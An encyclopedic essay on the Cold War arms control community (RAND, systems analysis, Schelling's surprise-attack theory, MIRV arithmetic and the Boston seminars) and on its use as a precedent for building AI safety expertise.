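# The Cold War arms control experts as a precedent for building AI safety expertise

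## What the arms control community was and why it is compared with AI safety

The Cold War arms control community was a loose network of American strategists, economists and physical scientists who, between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, worked out how two hostile powers could keep large nuclear arsenals and avoid an unintended war. Its members met at the RAND Corporation (a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force), in seminars at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on White House science panels, and at the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists talked in private. Several of them later held government office. Their ideas appear in the 1963 treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests, the Washington–Moscow hotline of the same year, and the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defenses.

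Some people who want more experts on AI safety draw on this history. They point out that strategists and scientists had worked on arms control for years before the superpowers were ready to agree on anything, so when agreement became possible, there were ideas to negotiate from and people who could staff the offices. They argue that AI may reach a similar period, when governments must make hard decisions fast, and that anyone who starts learning the subject then will be too late, so training should start now. This argument assumes that the arms control experts made a difference and that their early start was one reason why. It also assumes that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for early training to help in the same way, which could be false even if the history is right.

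### Epistemic communities

Political scientists call a network of this kind an epistemic community, from the Greek word for knowledge. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from quite different disciplines. Four things hold them together:

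1. They share values, which give them a reason to act at all. Arms controllers thought that preventing a nuclear war mattered more than being ready to win one.
2. They share beliefs about cause and effect. A typical one in this case was that weapons vulnerable to a surprise attack tempt both sides to shoot first.
3. They share standards of evidence, that is, the group's own criteria for deciding which claims to accept. Strategists and physicists alike trusted formal models and technical calculation.
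4. They share a policy project, to which they apply their expertise because they think people will be better off for it. Here the project was to make the existing balance of weapons less dangerous.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, an article in the same journal issue, Adler (1992) applied the definition to nuclear arms control. Most writing on epistemic communities had covered international networks, but Adler studied a national one. Adler argued that the network first persuaded the American government of its ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union.

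Haas argued that governments listen to such experts when they are uncertain. Officials who do not understand a technical problem cannot easily tell where their own country's interests lie, so they turn to specialists who can explain how it works and what would follow from each choice. The specialists provide an interpretation, which is something between raw data and guesswork, and if some of them then take jobs in the bureaucracy, that interpretation can become routine. Nuclear strategy fitted this pattern unusually well because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had the bomb, so a general had no more experience of one than an economist did. Haas added that the distribution of power between states still limits how far expert advice can shape what they do.

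### Two factions and their rivals

The arms control community had no clear boundaries. The historian Benjamin Wilson's research covers Manhattan Project physicists, disarmament advocates, academic defense consultants and RAND strategists, according to *Benjamin Wilson*, a profile from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Adler divides these people into two main groups.

The strategists expected deterrence to last. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a punishment that no attacker would accept. Bernard Brodie, a scholar of naval strategy who later worked at RAND, saw its importance almost at once. He wrote in 1946 that the military had until then existed to win wars, but that from now on "its chief purpose must be to avert them." Thomas Schelling, an economist who became the group's best-known theorist, thought along similar lines, as did Morton Halperin, the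 younger political scientist with whom he wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*. They regarded nuclear weapons as permanent and thought it sensible to manage the threat well.

Many of the scientists would have preferred to abolish nuclear weapons. Some had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and had hoped in 1946 that an international authority would take charge of atomic energy. When that failed, and as the arsenals grew, they came to support arms control as a temporary measure. Practical experience led some to the same view. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer and later President Kennedy's science adviser, had been staff director of the Gaither study, a secret 1957 review of how the United States might protect itself from nuclear attack. According to a passage that Adler quotes, the study convinced Wiesner that no defense effort could prevent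 an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept trying to match it.

The two groups agreed about the next step but disagreed about the final goal, so a scientist might regard a strategist's plan as a stopgap. This fits a little awkwardly with shared values, the first item in Haas's definition. Adler acknowledged the difficulty, describing the community as several factions with common ground against their rivals and using the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs. Hatred of nuclear war and a common project were arguably enough, at least while the project was making progress.

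Their most important rivals wanted nuclear superiority. William Borden, a young lawyer and former bomber pilot, had set out much of the case in *There Will Be No Time*, published in the same year as Brodie's essay. Borden expected countries to use nuclear weapons in war as they had used other weapons, and he thought one side could win. He expected the bombs to fall on military installations, because each side would spare the other's cities for fear of losing its own. Advocates of superiority thought safety came from having more and better weapons than the Soviet Union, together with active defenses. This view had strong support in the Air Force. Civilian strategists from RAND and the universities, on both sides of the argument, are now usually called defense intellectuals, so the label does not indicate what someone thought about arms control.

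There was also a peace movement, which wanted abolition, general disarmament or world government. Its main American organisation, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), had a very different idea of peace from the arms controllers but sometimes helped them.

### The nuclear ideas they argued about

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Counterforce means aiming at those forces, or at military targets more generally, instead of at cities. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker in return. The standard example is missiles on submarines at sea, which are hard for an attacker to find and destroy.

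When both countries have a second-strike capability, neither gains by attacking first, even in a crisis when each fears that the other is about to attack. This condition is called strategic stability. The arms controllers thought it depended less on the number of weapons each side had than on their type and how exposed they were to attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent essay on Schelling's thought, notes that strategists never agreed on one definition of the term, though the core idea of mutual vulnerability was easy enough to understand.

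Whether striking first is an advantage can depend on the kind of weapon each side has. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, with one warhead on each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has nothing left to face the other 50, so striking first is foolish. Now suppose each missile carries three warheads that can hit different targets, an arrangement known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). Destroying all 100 silos still takes 200 warheads, but 67 missiles can carry them, which leaves the attacker with 33 missiles and the victim with none. The two sides have equal forces in both cases, but in the second, both know that whoever fires first wins.

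Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to shoot down incoming missiles, raised a similar worry. A defense that could not stop 100 missiles might stop the 50 that survived a first strike. A country with such a defense might then think it could attack without suffering serious retaliation, and its opponent, fearing this, would want to build more missiles or fire sooner.

This reasoning ultimately leads to the odd conclusion that each country is safer if its enemy's weapons are secure and its own cities are open to attack. Most senior officers found this hard to accept. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, the theory seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even target Soviet forces, and perhaps not defend American cities if that ever became possible.

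The same reasoning separates arms control from disarmament. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons as an end in itself. Arms control means any measure that makes existing weapons less likely to cause a war, or less destructive if one comes, whether or not their number falls. A government can practise arms control on its own, without a treaty, by moving missiles from exposed airfields to submarines or fitting its warheads with locks against unauthorised use. A treaty that cuts numbers may be bad arms control if the remaining weapons are easy targets. The historian James Cameron recounts that in the winter of 1985 Schelling complained in *Foreign Affairs* that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s, because negotiators had drifted away from its basic aim of strategic stability.

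### From the Baruch plan to SALT

The period runs from a failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control to the first agreements that limited the superpowers' main nuclear forces.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes the Baruch plan at the United Nations: an international authority would take over atomic weapons production, and no other country could build the bomb. The Soviet Union refuses. |
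| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 1957 | Scientists hold the first Pugwash conference in July. The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, and President Eisenhower responds by giving a panel of scientists, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), direct access to the White House. |
| 1958 | Experts from East and West meet in Geneva, first on how to detect nuclear tests and later on how to prevent surprise attack. |
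| 1960–1961 | Harvard and MIT scholars hold a summer study on arms control, and the main books of the new field appear. Congress creates the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers close to war. |
| June 1963 | The hotline agreement sets up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow for use in emergencies. |
| August 1963 | The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remain legal. |
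| 1967 | The Outer Space Treaty bars nuclear weapons from orbit. In September the United States announces Sentinel, a light ABM system. |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament talks. |
| 1969 | President Nixon replaces Sentinel with Safeguard, which mainly protects missile silos. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki in November. |
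| May 1972 | The ABM Treaty limits each superpower to two small missile defense sites. The Interim Agreement freezes the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither one restricts MIRVs. |

None of the agreements between 1963 and 1972 abolished the weapons that could destroy both countries, so they achieved little as disarmament. The arms controllers, however, considered the ABM Treaty their greatest success because it deliberately left both populations exposed to attack.

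### Who makes the comparison with AI

Interest in the arms control community as a model for organising experts comes partly from people close to AI safety. Langosco (2023), in *Linkpost*, recommended Adler's article to readers of a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, as an example of how experts who act strategically can sway powerful institutions, and likened the arms controllers to the effective altruism movement. An earlier post, Langosco's *Linkpost* (2022), reviewed a report on how Leo Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb, despite their standing. The later story appeals partly because it seems to show experts doing better. Among academics, Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, concluded that organised epistemic communities can help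 bring about arms control for military AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also looks to nuclear expert communities for guidance.

Others want to borrow arms control methods. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to help work out how rival states could verify limits on military AI, for which inspectors have no equivalent of a radiation detector. Nuclear specialists are also turning to AI. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* urges them to apply what they know about building norms, institutions and verification tools, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can now alter global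 security faster than governments can write rules. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws lessons from the Baruch plan about states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and from SALT about building trust.

A few writers read the same history as a warning. Wilson's book *Strange Stability* argues that the science advisers "wore a progressive face" while protecting existing arrangements, as Wilson put it in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). In a blog post about the book, also titled *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) suspects that "safety" and "alignment" may let the insiders who define those words steer AI policy, as "stability" once did for arms control.

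## How RAND produced nuclear strategists, 1946–1960

Many strategists on both sides of the argument over nuclear superiority learned the subject at RAND, which had hired them as economists, mathematicians, physicists or political scientists. James Digby, who spent 40 years there as an analyst and manager, wrote in a 1996 RAND anniversary volume that most of the early staff knew little about air strategy. One colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and another organised games of Kriegspiel, a kind of blind chess from the old German General Staff. Digby thought history could teach them only a limited amount about nuclear war, so they had to work out much of the subject as they went along.

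### From Air Force project to independent corporation

RAND began because the Air Force wanted civilian scientists to keep working on its problems after the Second World War. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, described this need in a November 1944 memorandum. He discussed how to meet it with Franklin Collbohm, an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. Collbohm later told Congress that no government agency had been suited to "buying brains rather than bolts and nuts." Arnold gave Douglas a contract for Project RAND (short for "research and development") without competitive bids or approval from Congress, according to the journalist Friedman's *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* (1963).

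The project started work in 1946 with Collbohm in charge and a council of aircraft executives overseeing it. Collbohm soon concluded that it had to leave Douglas. Otherwise, he told Congress, nobody would think its advice objective, "whether or not it was." The RAND Corporation became an independent nonprofit in May 1948 and took over the Air Force contract that November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Ford Foundation helped pay for the move. Friedman describes a promised $500,000 loan that later became a $1 million grant. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* instead describes a loan and a bank guarantee that together provided $1 million, which Ford increased in 1952 so that RAND could study more subjects.

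RAND then grew quickly. According to Friedman, its income rose from about $3.5 million in 1948 to about $20 million in 1962. Over roughly the same period, its staff grew from about 255 to nearly 1,100, of whom about 730 were researchers. The Air Force provided all of RAND's income in the early years and still more than 80 percent in the early 1960s. Only a small share of the staff worked on nuclear strategy. RAND (1956) counted about 400 technical staff in one division that trained air defense crews, and many others designed or assessed aircraft, missiles and satellites.

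### What made it a good place to learn

The Air Force gave RAND a continuing research program with special emphasis on long-term problems, so a study could run for years. Arnold had also secured the researchers' freedom to start their own research and to turn down Air Force requests that did not suit them, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*.

The Air Force also let RAND's researchers see secret information about its operations, technology, intelligence and plans, which few university scholars could have obtained. In *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), a collection of former staff members' memories, a secretary recalled that new employees spent several weeks in an uncleared area known as "Purgatory" while they waited for a temporary clearance. The nuclear physicists worked "behind the glass curtain," which required a higher clearance.

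Around 1955 RAND had seven technical divisions: aircraft, economics, electronics, mathematics, missiles, nuclear physics and social science. A large study drew specialists from several of them. A RAND speaker explained why to Air Force advisers at about that time. People reasonably trust experts' intuition within their own fields, the speaker said, but a question about future air warfare involves technology, logistics, economics, politics and the enemy's choices, and nobody is an expert in all of these or in how they interact. A mixed team could perhaps do better. David Riesman, a Harvard social scientist and critic of RAND, told Friedman that RAND had succeeded at this kind of collaboration where universities had failed.

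Much of the learning happened through argument. The mathematician John Williams designed RAND's headquarters so that people from different departments would run into each other. Collbohm read the research memoranda, walked the corridors and sent authors to colleagues who had worked on something related. Researchers had to defend their findings at internal reviews before taking them to the Air Force. Carl Builder, a RAND defense analyst, wrote in the 1996 volume that specialists down the hall were often the first to attack new ideas, which threatened their existing knowledge.

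### Systems analysis and the bomber bases

These teams used a method called systems analysis. Ed Paxson, who led RAND's first large study of an air campaign against the Soviet Union, chose the name to distinguish it from wartime operations research. Operations researchers had mostly looked for better ways to use existing equipment. Systems analysts compared whole forces that a government might build over the next decade, taking into account the aircraft, bases, fuel, defenses and likely enemy response. They looked for the "preferred" force, which RAND defined in economic terms as the one that did a given job at the lowest cost or, equivalently, provided the most capability for a given budget.

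The best-known example began in 1951, when the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Its jet bombers could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States without refuelling. According to Builder, Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their bombers first, so they worried less about what might happen to the bases than about where bombers would be most effective.

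Albert Wohlstetter, a logician who had also run a business building prefabricated houses, led the study. His team changed the question from where the overseas bases should go to which arrangement of bases, at home and abroad, would give the United States the most striking power in a war if the Soviet Union was also attacking the bombers. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, an outline for a later talk, Wohlstetter (1958) described framing the question as harder than building models. He thought a good analysis starts and ends with the Air Force's objectives but may refine them along the way.

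*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known by its report number, R-266, started from the Air Force's existing plan for its 1956 force. The force would consist mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, with some 300 larger B-36s. Most would stay at 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. When war broke out, the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas.

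The team then worked out how the result depended on a base's distance from its targets, the best places for entering Soviet airspace, its sources of supply, and the places from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base near the Soviet Union saves fuel and tankers, but Soviet bombers can reach it easily. With such trade-offs in mind, the team compared four ways of operating in wartime.

| Wartime system | Main advantage | Main problem |
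|---|---|---|
| Bombers operate from advanced overseas bases | Short flights to targets | The enemy could destroy many bombers on the ground |
| Bombers operate from intermediate overseas bases | Less exposed than the advanced bases | Still more vulnerable than any system that operates from the United States |
| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Far less vulnerable on the ground | Tankers cost so much that the force shrinks drastically |
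| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel on the ground overseas | Bombers spend little time at exposed bases | Needs many refuelling bases |

Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose a fixed budget buys 1,000 bombers if they operate from overseas bases, and a Soviet attack destroys 700 of them on the ground, leaving 300. With air refuelling, the same budget buys only 400 bombers, because the rest of the budget goes on tankers, but 350 survive. With ground refuelling, it buys 800, and 600 survive. The overseas system has the most bombers before the attack and the fewest after it.

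The real calculation was far more detailed but ranked the options in the same order. The team expected most of the force under the Air Force's earlier plan to suffer serious damage on the ground, and estimated that this plan had the least destructive potential and ground refuelling the most. Air refuelling was useful as a supplement, but relying on it entirely would be expensive. Bombers would also be able to make less use of darkness, and Soviet fighters would have fewer directions to cover, because the shortest routes from the United States approach Russia from the north.

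Bases inside the United States were also vulnerable, but less so. The team recommended better radar warning for these bases and faster evacuation of their bombers and crews. A second RAND group independently confirmed this part of the findings.

The team knew there was a serious case for overseas bases. In their 1952 working paper *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen considered the possibility that a force based overseas could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. The value of this advantage depended on how the campaign unfolded over time, a factor that most of RAND's formal analyses had left out but the Air Force considered very important. The advantage would matter less if the bombers did not survive the first day.

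### Three years of work and a partial success

The team began work in the summer of 1951 and sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff. They finished this phase of the work in 1953 and, according to a later RAND report, briefed it extensively throughout the Air Staff and at various commands. The full written report followed in April 1954, nearly three years after they began. The briefings were important because RAND had no power to make the Air Force act. Builder recalled that the researchers pressed their case aggressively and did not endear themselves to the officers who opposed it.

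They could at least answer detailed questions. They had visited bases of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and could consult specialists in construction, repairs and air defense. In *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952), RAND's cost analysts had even worked out what it would take to spread a single wing of B-36s over several bases. Digby believed such studies were a major reason people took RAND's broader recommendations seriously.

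It is harder to say how much the Air Force changed as a result. RAND now credits the study with moving the United States from a first-strike to a second-strike posture, which seems too strong. Wohlstetter and his colleagues wrote in 1954 that the Air Force's plans already contained many elements of their preferred system and were moving closer to it. Some medium-bomber wings had adopted refuelling bases, and the heavy bombers already used something similar. The team attributed the changes in the plans to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile. The briefings may have hastened these changes, but the Air Force would probably have made some of them anyway.

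Later accounts also make the proposal sound more radical than it was. Builder wrote that the Air Force would have had to abandon or harden many overseas bases and rely more on tankers. But the team had rejected complete reliance on air refuelling and thought most of the planned overseas sites were in suitable regions. They wanted bombers to stop briefly at these sites rather than operate from them. As late as 1960, Wohlstetter assured a critic in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered such bases indispensable.

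The team's lasting contribution was probably its test of how much of the force would survive an attack. The team soon applied the test to its own advice. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), written in February 1954 before the full report had appeared, warned that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning and leave no time to evacuate the bombers. According to Digby, the Air Force at first resisted the idea of hardened shelters but accepted it around 1960, when Henry Rowen, one of Wohlstetter's co-authors, argued for putting Atlas missiles in underground silos.

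### What visitors took away

RAND taught its approach to outsiders. Around 1955, about 60 officers and civilian scientists took a RAND course on what systems analysis could and could not do. A similar course for decision-makers later used the bomber-base study as a case history. The lectures from that course appear in Quade (2000), *Analysis for military decisions*.

Scholars came for longer stays. Thomas Schelling, who spent parts of 1957 and 1958 at RAND, told Friedman that professors went there for the salaries, the climate, the prestige and the freedom from teaching. Some also wanted to affect policy. Schelling called RAND "an ivory tower that is part of the real world." Visiting theorists also had daily contact with people who knew exactly how an attack might destroy a bomber force. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked colleagues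 for criticism and advice, including Schelling, Bernard Brodie, the reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz, and William Kaufmann, who was then developing the case for counterforce.

Brodie was by then working on nuclear strategy at RAND, where he wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age*. Digby called it the first book of its kind and said that everyone concerned with the subject read it. Such books brought ideas from classified research to people without a clearance. RAND encouraged this, and by the mid-1950s it was issuing about 100 unclassified papers a year and had placed reports in 40 libraries around the country.

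### Why RAND produced both arms controllers and their opponents

Schelling, Katz and another RAND analyst, Lewis Bohn, became arms controllers. Herman Kahn and Kaufmann came from the same circle but were better known for planning how to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage. Kahn had learned from some of the people who influenced the arms controllers. In a RAND text on systems analysis, he and Mann credited Wohlstetter and Andrew Marshall, an analyst who had commented on a draft of R-266, with an important part in their intellectual development.

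The method could not settle the disagreement, because the answer depended on what the analyst was trying to maximise. Wohlstetter's team had measured American striking power. By that measure, protecting American bombers and destroying Soviet ones are both gains, but an analyst who cares most about strategic stability will see destroying Soviet bombers as a danger. R-266 concerned only the safety of American forces, so a reader could accept all its calculations and still take either side.

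Kahn's interest in civil defense followed from similar reasoning. Digby recalled that by the mid-1950s Kahn and Wohlstetter had noticed that shelters, air defenses and attacks on enemy weapons all reduced the damage the Soviet Union could do. If an attack would accomplish less, the Soviet Union had less reason to launch one. An arms controller could object to shelters on the same grounds as to missile defenses. Katz's field was just as ambiguous, since a satellite photograph that helps a bomber crew find a missile site can also help a government check that a rival is keeping a treaty.

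For some time these differences did not amount to separate camps. Robert Levine, a RAND economist, later sorted participants in the nuclear debate into schools and, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, put Schelling, Morton Halperin, Kahn, the physicist Edward Teller and himself in the same one. All five wanted a second-strike capability and thought that nuclear threats could serve political purposes. Their differences became important only when they had to decide whether the Soviet Union should also have secure forces.

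### The Air Force's influence on the questions

Critics have long suspected that Air Force funding shaped RAND's research. Friedman wrote that until the mid-1950s RAND supplied the Air Force with ideas for new weapons and strategic justifications for weapons it already wanted. Friedman thought RAND's researchers could be quite independent but rarely departed from the Air Force's basic view of the Cold War. Alex Abella, in a history of RAND, made the harsher charge that its analysts were "the advocates, planners, and courtiers of an ever-expanding America" (quoted in Schwarz 2008, *America's Think Tank*).

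RAND's defenders reply with stories of defiance. In one of the recollections Digby collected, the engineer Bill Graham described a study of Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, which competed with the Air Force's bombers. General Curtis LeMay telephoned to stop the study and threatened to cancel RAND's contract. Collbohm told him to go ahead and said the story would be in the newspapers the next morning. The study went forward and concluded that Polaris was not such a bad idea for the country. These are fond memories written down decades later, and the bulletin that first printed them declined to guarantee their accuracy. There is also outside evidence from a former official, who recalled in American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* that opponents of the B-70, a new bomber LeMay badly wanted, had relied mainly on RAND studies.

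The Air Force did not dictate RAND's answers, but it seems to have influenced the choice of questions. RAND's first big studies were about strategic bombing, partly because many of its early staff came from the aircraft industry and partly because bombing was the Air Force's most pressing concern. The bomber-base team challenged the Air Force's plan but accepted that the Air Force needed a large bomber force to attack the Soviet Union. In the mid-1950s, Air Force offices sent RAND a list of long-range problems to study, and RAND found that it had already begun or scheduled work on most of them. A RAND speaker presented this as proof of good mutual understanding, but it also suggests that RAND's researchers, who had considerable freedom, were choosing much the same subjects as their sponsor.

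Funding also limited what RAND's staff could work on. Collbohm thought that RAND should have only one client, so that the Air Force could trust it completely. In 1960 Ed Barlow, who had led some of RAND's largest studies, told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something more constructive. Collbohm said that he was free to do so, but that there would be no money to pay him. Barlow left soon afterwards.

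## The theory of arms control and the university seminars that shaped it

Arms control theory grew out of a worry about surprise attack. Schelling (1958) asked in the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational opponents could end up in a war that neither wanted, because each feared that the other would strike first out of fear. Over the next three years, Schelling and others, many of them at Harvard and MIT, built on this paper and concluded that rivals could work together to make striking first less attractive, even if they did not trust each other.

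### A game of mutual fear

Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may suspect that the householder thinks so, and either may shoot first to avoid being shot.

He turned this into a game in which two players each choose to wait or strike. The payoffs below rescale his numbers without changing the results.

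| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 3 | 0 |
| You strike | 2 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both players, so if each were sure the other would wait, both would wait. Schelling then added a known probability, p, that a player attacks anyway, through accident or irrationality, or because the payoffs are not what they seem. Waiting is then worth 3 × (1 − p), and striking is worth 2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p. The two are equal when p is 0.5. If p is 0.2, waiting is better because it is worth 2.4 and striking 1.8, but if p is 0.8, striking is better because it is worth 1.2 and waiting 0.6.

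One dangerous player is enough to start a war. Suppose Red has a 0.8 chance of attacking even when it has no reason to, and Blue has a 0.2 chance. If Red only had to worry about that 0.2 chance, it could safely wait. But Blue has good reason to strike Red, and Red knows this, so Red deliberately strikes too.

In this game, fear does not build up step by step, although Schelling had expected it to. If both chances are below the limit, the players wait and their suspicions add nothing to the danger, but if either chance is above it, both attack.

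Survivable forces raise the limit. If a player protects its missiles so well that waiting while the other strikes is worth 0.8 instead of 0, waiting is the better choice until p reaches about 0.83, so the player can hold back in a much worse crisis. The other player also gains less from a surprise attack. New weapons can lower the limit. If they raised the payoff for striking first from 2 to 2.8 in the original game, the limit would fall to about 0.17.

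A player may benefit from helping its rival feel safe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) compared the players to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

Schelling did get a gradual spiral when he added imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely unless the equipment improves. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Both would often be safer if they agreed to react less readily, but neither can check what evidence the other will require in an emergency. Survivable forces help here too, because a government that has them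 can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

The model assumes that both players know the payoffs and the basic chance of an attack, which no government knew. It shows which changes would make war more or less likely, but not how close a real crisis is to war.

### Counting missiles and warheads

The effect of multiple warheads is clearer in an example where weapons sometimes miss. Suppose each side has 100 missiles and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying the missile it targets.

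If two sides each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker who fires all of its missiles destroys about 70 of the enemy's. The victim then has about 30 left and the attacker has none.

If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each target. A target then survives only if both warheads fail, a chance of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The attacker needs 200 warheads, which 67 missiles can carry.

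| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 30 | About 9 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 30 | About 27 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 33 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 99 |

Suppose the attacker also has a defense that can stop 25 warheads. It looks almost useless in peacetime, when the other side has 300. But a first strike would leave the victim with only about 27, of which about two would get through, and the attacker would still have 99 warheads to threaten the victim's cities. The defense would also work well if each missile carried a single warhead, letting through five of 30, but the attacker would then have no missiles left.

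Schelling had done similar arithmetic for single-warhead missiles. He supposed that a country needed 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. If the country started with 200 missiles, an attacker would need just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it started with 400, the attacker would need more than 800, and if it started with 800, more than 2,400. Two large forces could therefore be more stable than two small ones, and a government that wanted to cheat on a high limit would have to hide far more missiles.

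Schelling called this a greatly simplified picture and did not think it made a strong case for an arms race. The picture also depended on each missile having one warhead. If each carried three, 800 missiles would be enough for the 2,400 warheads, and an attacker would no longer need a larger force than its victim's.

### Judging weapons by the temptation to strike first

Schelling classed weapons by when their owner would want to use them. An exposed bomber is useless unless it takes off before the enemy attacks. A missile accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles is most valuable before those missiles have been fired. Both give their owner a reason to strike first. A well-hidden missile that can hit only cities does not, so Schelling called this kind of weapon "profoundly defensive."

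Schelling therefore thought Americans might welcome missile submarines on both sides. The Navy was urgently looking for better ways to find enemy submarines, and he agreed that it had to keep trying, partly to learn how to hide its own. But he suggested that Americans should perhaps also hope the problem had no solution. He compared the resulting balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each country's whole population at the other's mercy.

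Schelling thought countries could sometimes practise arms control without a treaty. By 1960 the nuclear powers had gone some time without testing, despite having no formal agreement, and each would probably have resumed if the other had. He counted this as arms control, along with the lines that patrolling bombers did not cross. Unwritten limits had to be simple enough for an enemy to recognise. In a limited war, both sides could see whether anyone had used a nuclear weapon, but they would find it much harder to agree on a maximum weapon size without talking.

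The theory was hard to apply to particular weapons. Schelling pointed out that a reconnaissance satellite might warn of an attack or help an attacker find targets. Accurate guidance looked dangerous, but mobile missiles that were hard to destroy might turn out to depend on it. Experts would disagree about such cases, and new technology might prove them wrong before negotiators had finished. So people who accepted the whole theory could still oppose each other on almost any specific proposal.

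### How the theory came together, 1955–1961

Schelling had forerunners besides Brodie and Wohlstetter. He called a 1956 article by C. W. Sherwin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which referred to a paper by Warren Amster, an excellent exception to the general lack of theory about deterrence. Leo Szilard published an article in the *Bulletin* in 1960 on how the superpowers could live with a nuclear stalemate.

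Diplomacy helped bring these ideas together. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies," under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. In November 1958, experts from ten countries met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference. The American delegation's advisers included Wohlstetter, whose *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that deterrence was much harder to maintain than most people thought. The Western experts wanted to discuss ways of watching bombers and missiles, but the Soviet side also wanted to discuss political and disarmament measures. The conference ended in December without an agreement.

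The American government had needed arms control experts before there were enough of them. Jerome Wiesner, who took part, later wrote that the American delegations to this and other arms talks had "very inadequate technical preparation" and no definite national position. The Soviet delegations often seemed even less prepared.

The conference still changed how people thought about the subject. Disarmament talks had treated weapons as the problem, but anyone trying to prevent surprise attack had to ask how to keep both sides' weapons safe. Schelling thought this focus caused much of the change in thinking about arms control around 1960. His own RAND paper on surprise attack and disarmament is dated 10 December 1958, when the delegates were still in Geneva.

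The seminars around Boston began at about the same time. Wiesner recalled that the groups had met over the previous two years but had been badly handicapped by having so little to read. He attributed the shortage to the fact that hardly anyone had worked on the subject, not to secrecy. Military secrets leaked constantly, he wrote, and even the classified literature had little about limiting arms.

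Gerald Holton, who edited *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, decided in late 1959 that there was enough good work on arms control for a special issue. *Arms Control* appeared in 1960. Holton thought nobody could have put together papers of this range and quality a year earlier. Wiesner chaired the guest editorial board, and Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT, was guest editor.

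The authors circulated their drafts, and on 20 and 21 May 1960 most of them met about 40 other specialists at a closed conference funded by a private foundation in Wisconsin. Wohlstetter and Rowen came from RAND, along with Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who had studied the spread of nuclear weapons. Several authors then substantially rewrote their papers. Like RAND's internal reviews, the meeting exposed new ideas to criticism from other fields, but the participants did not have to choose subjects that suited the Air Force.

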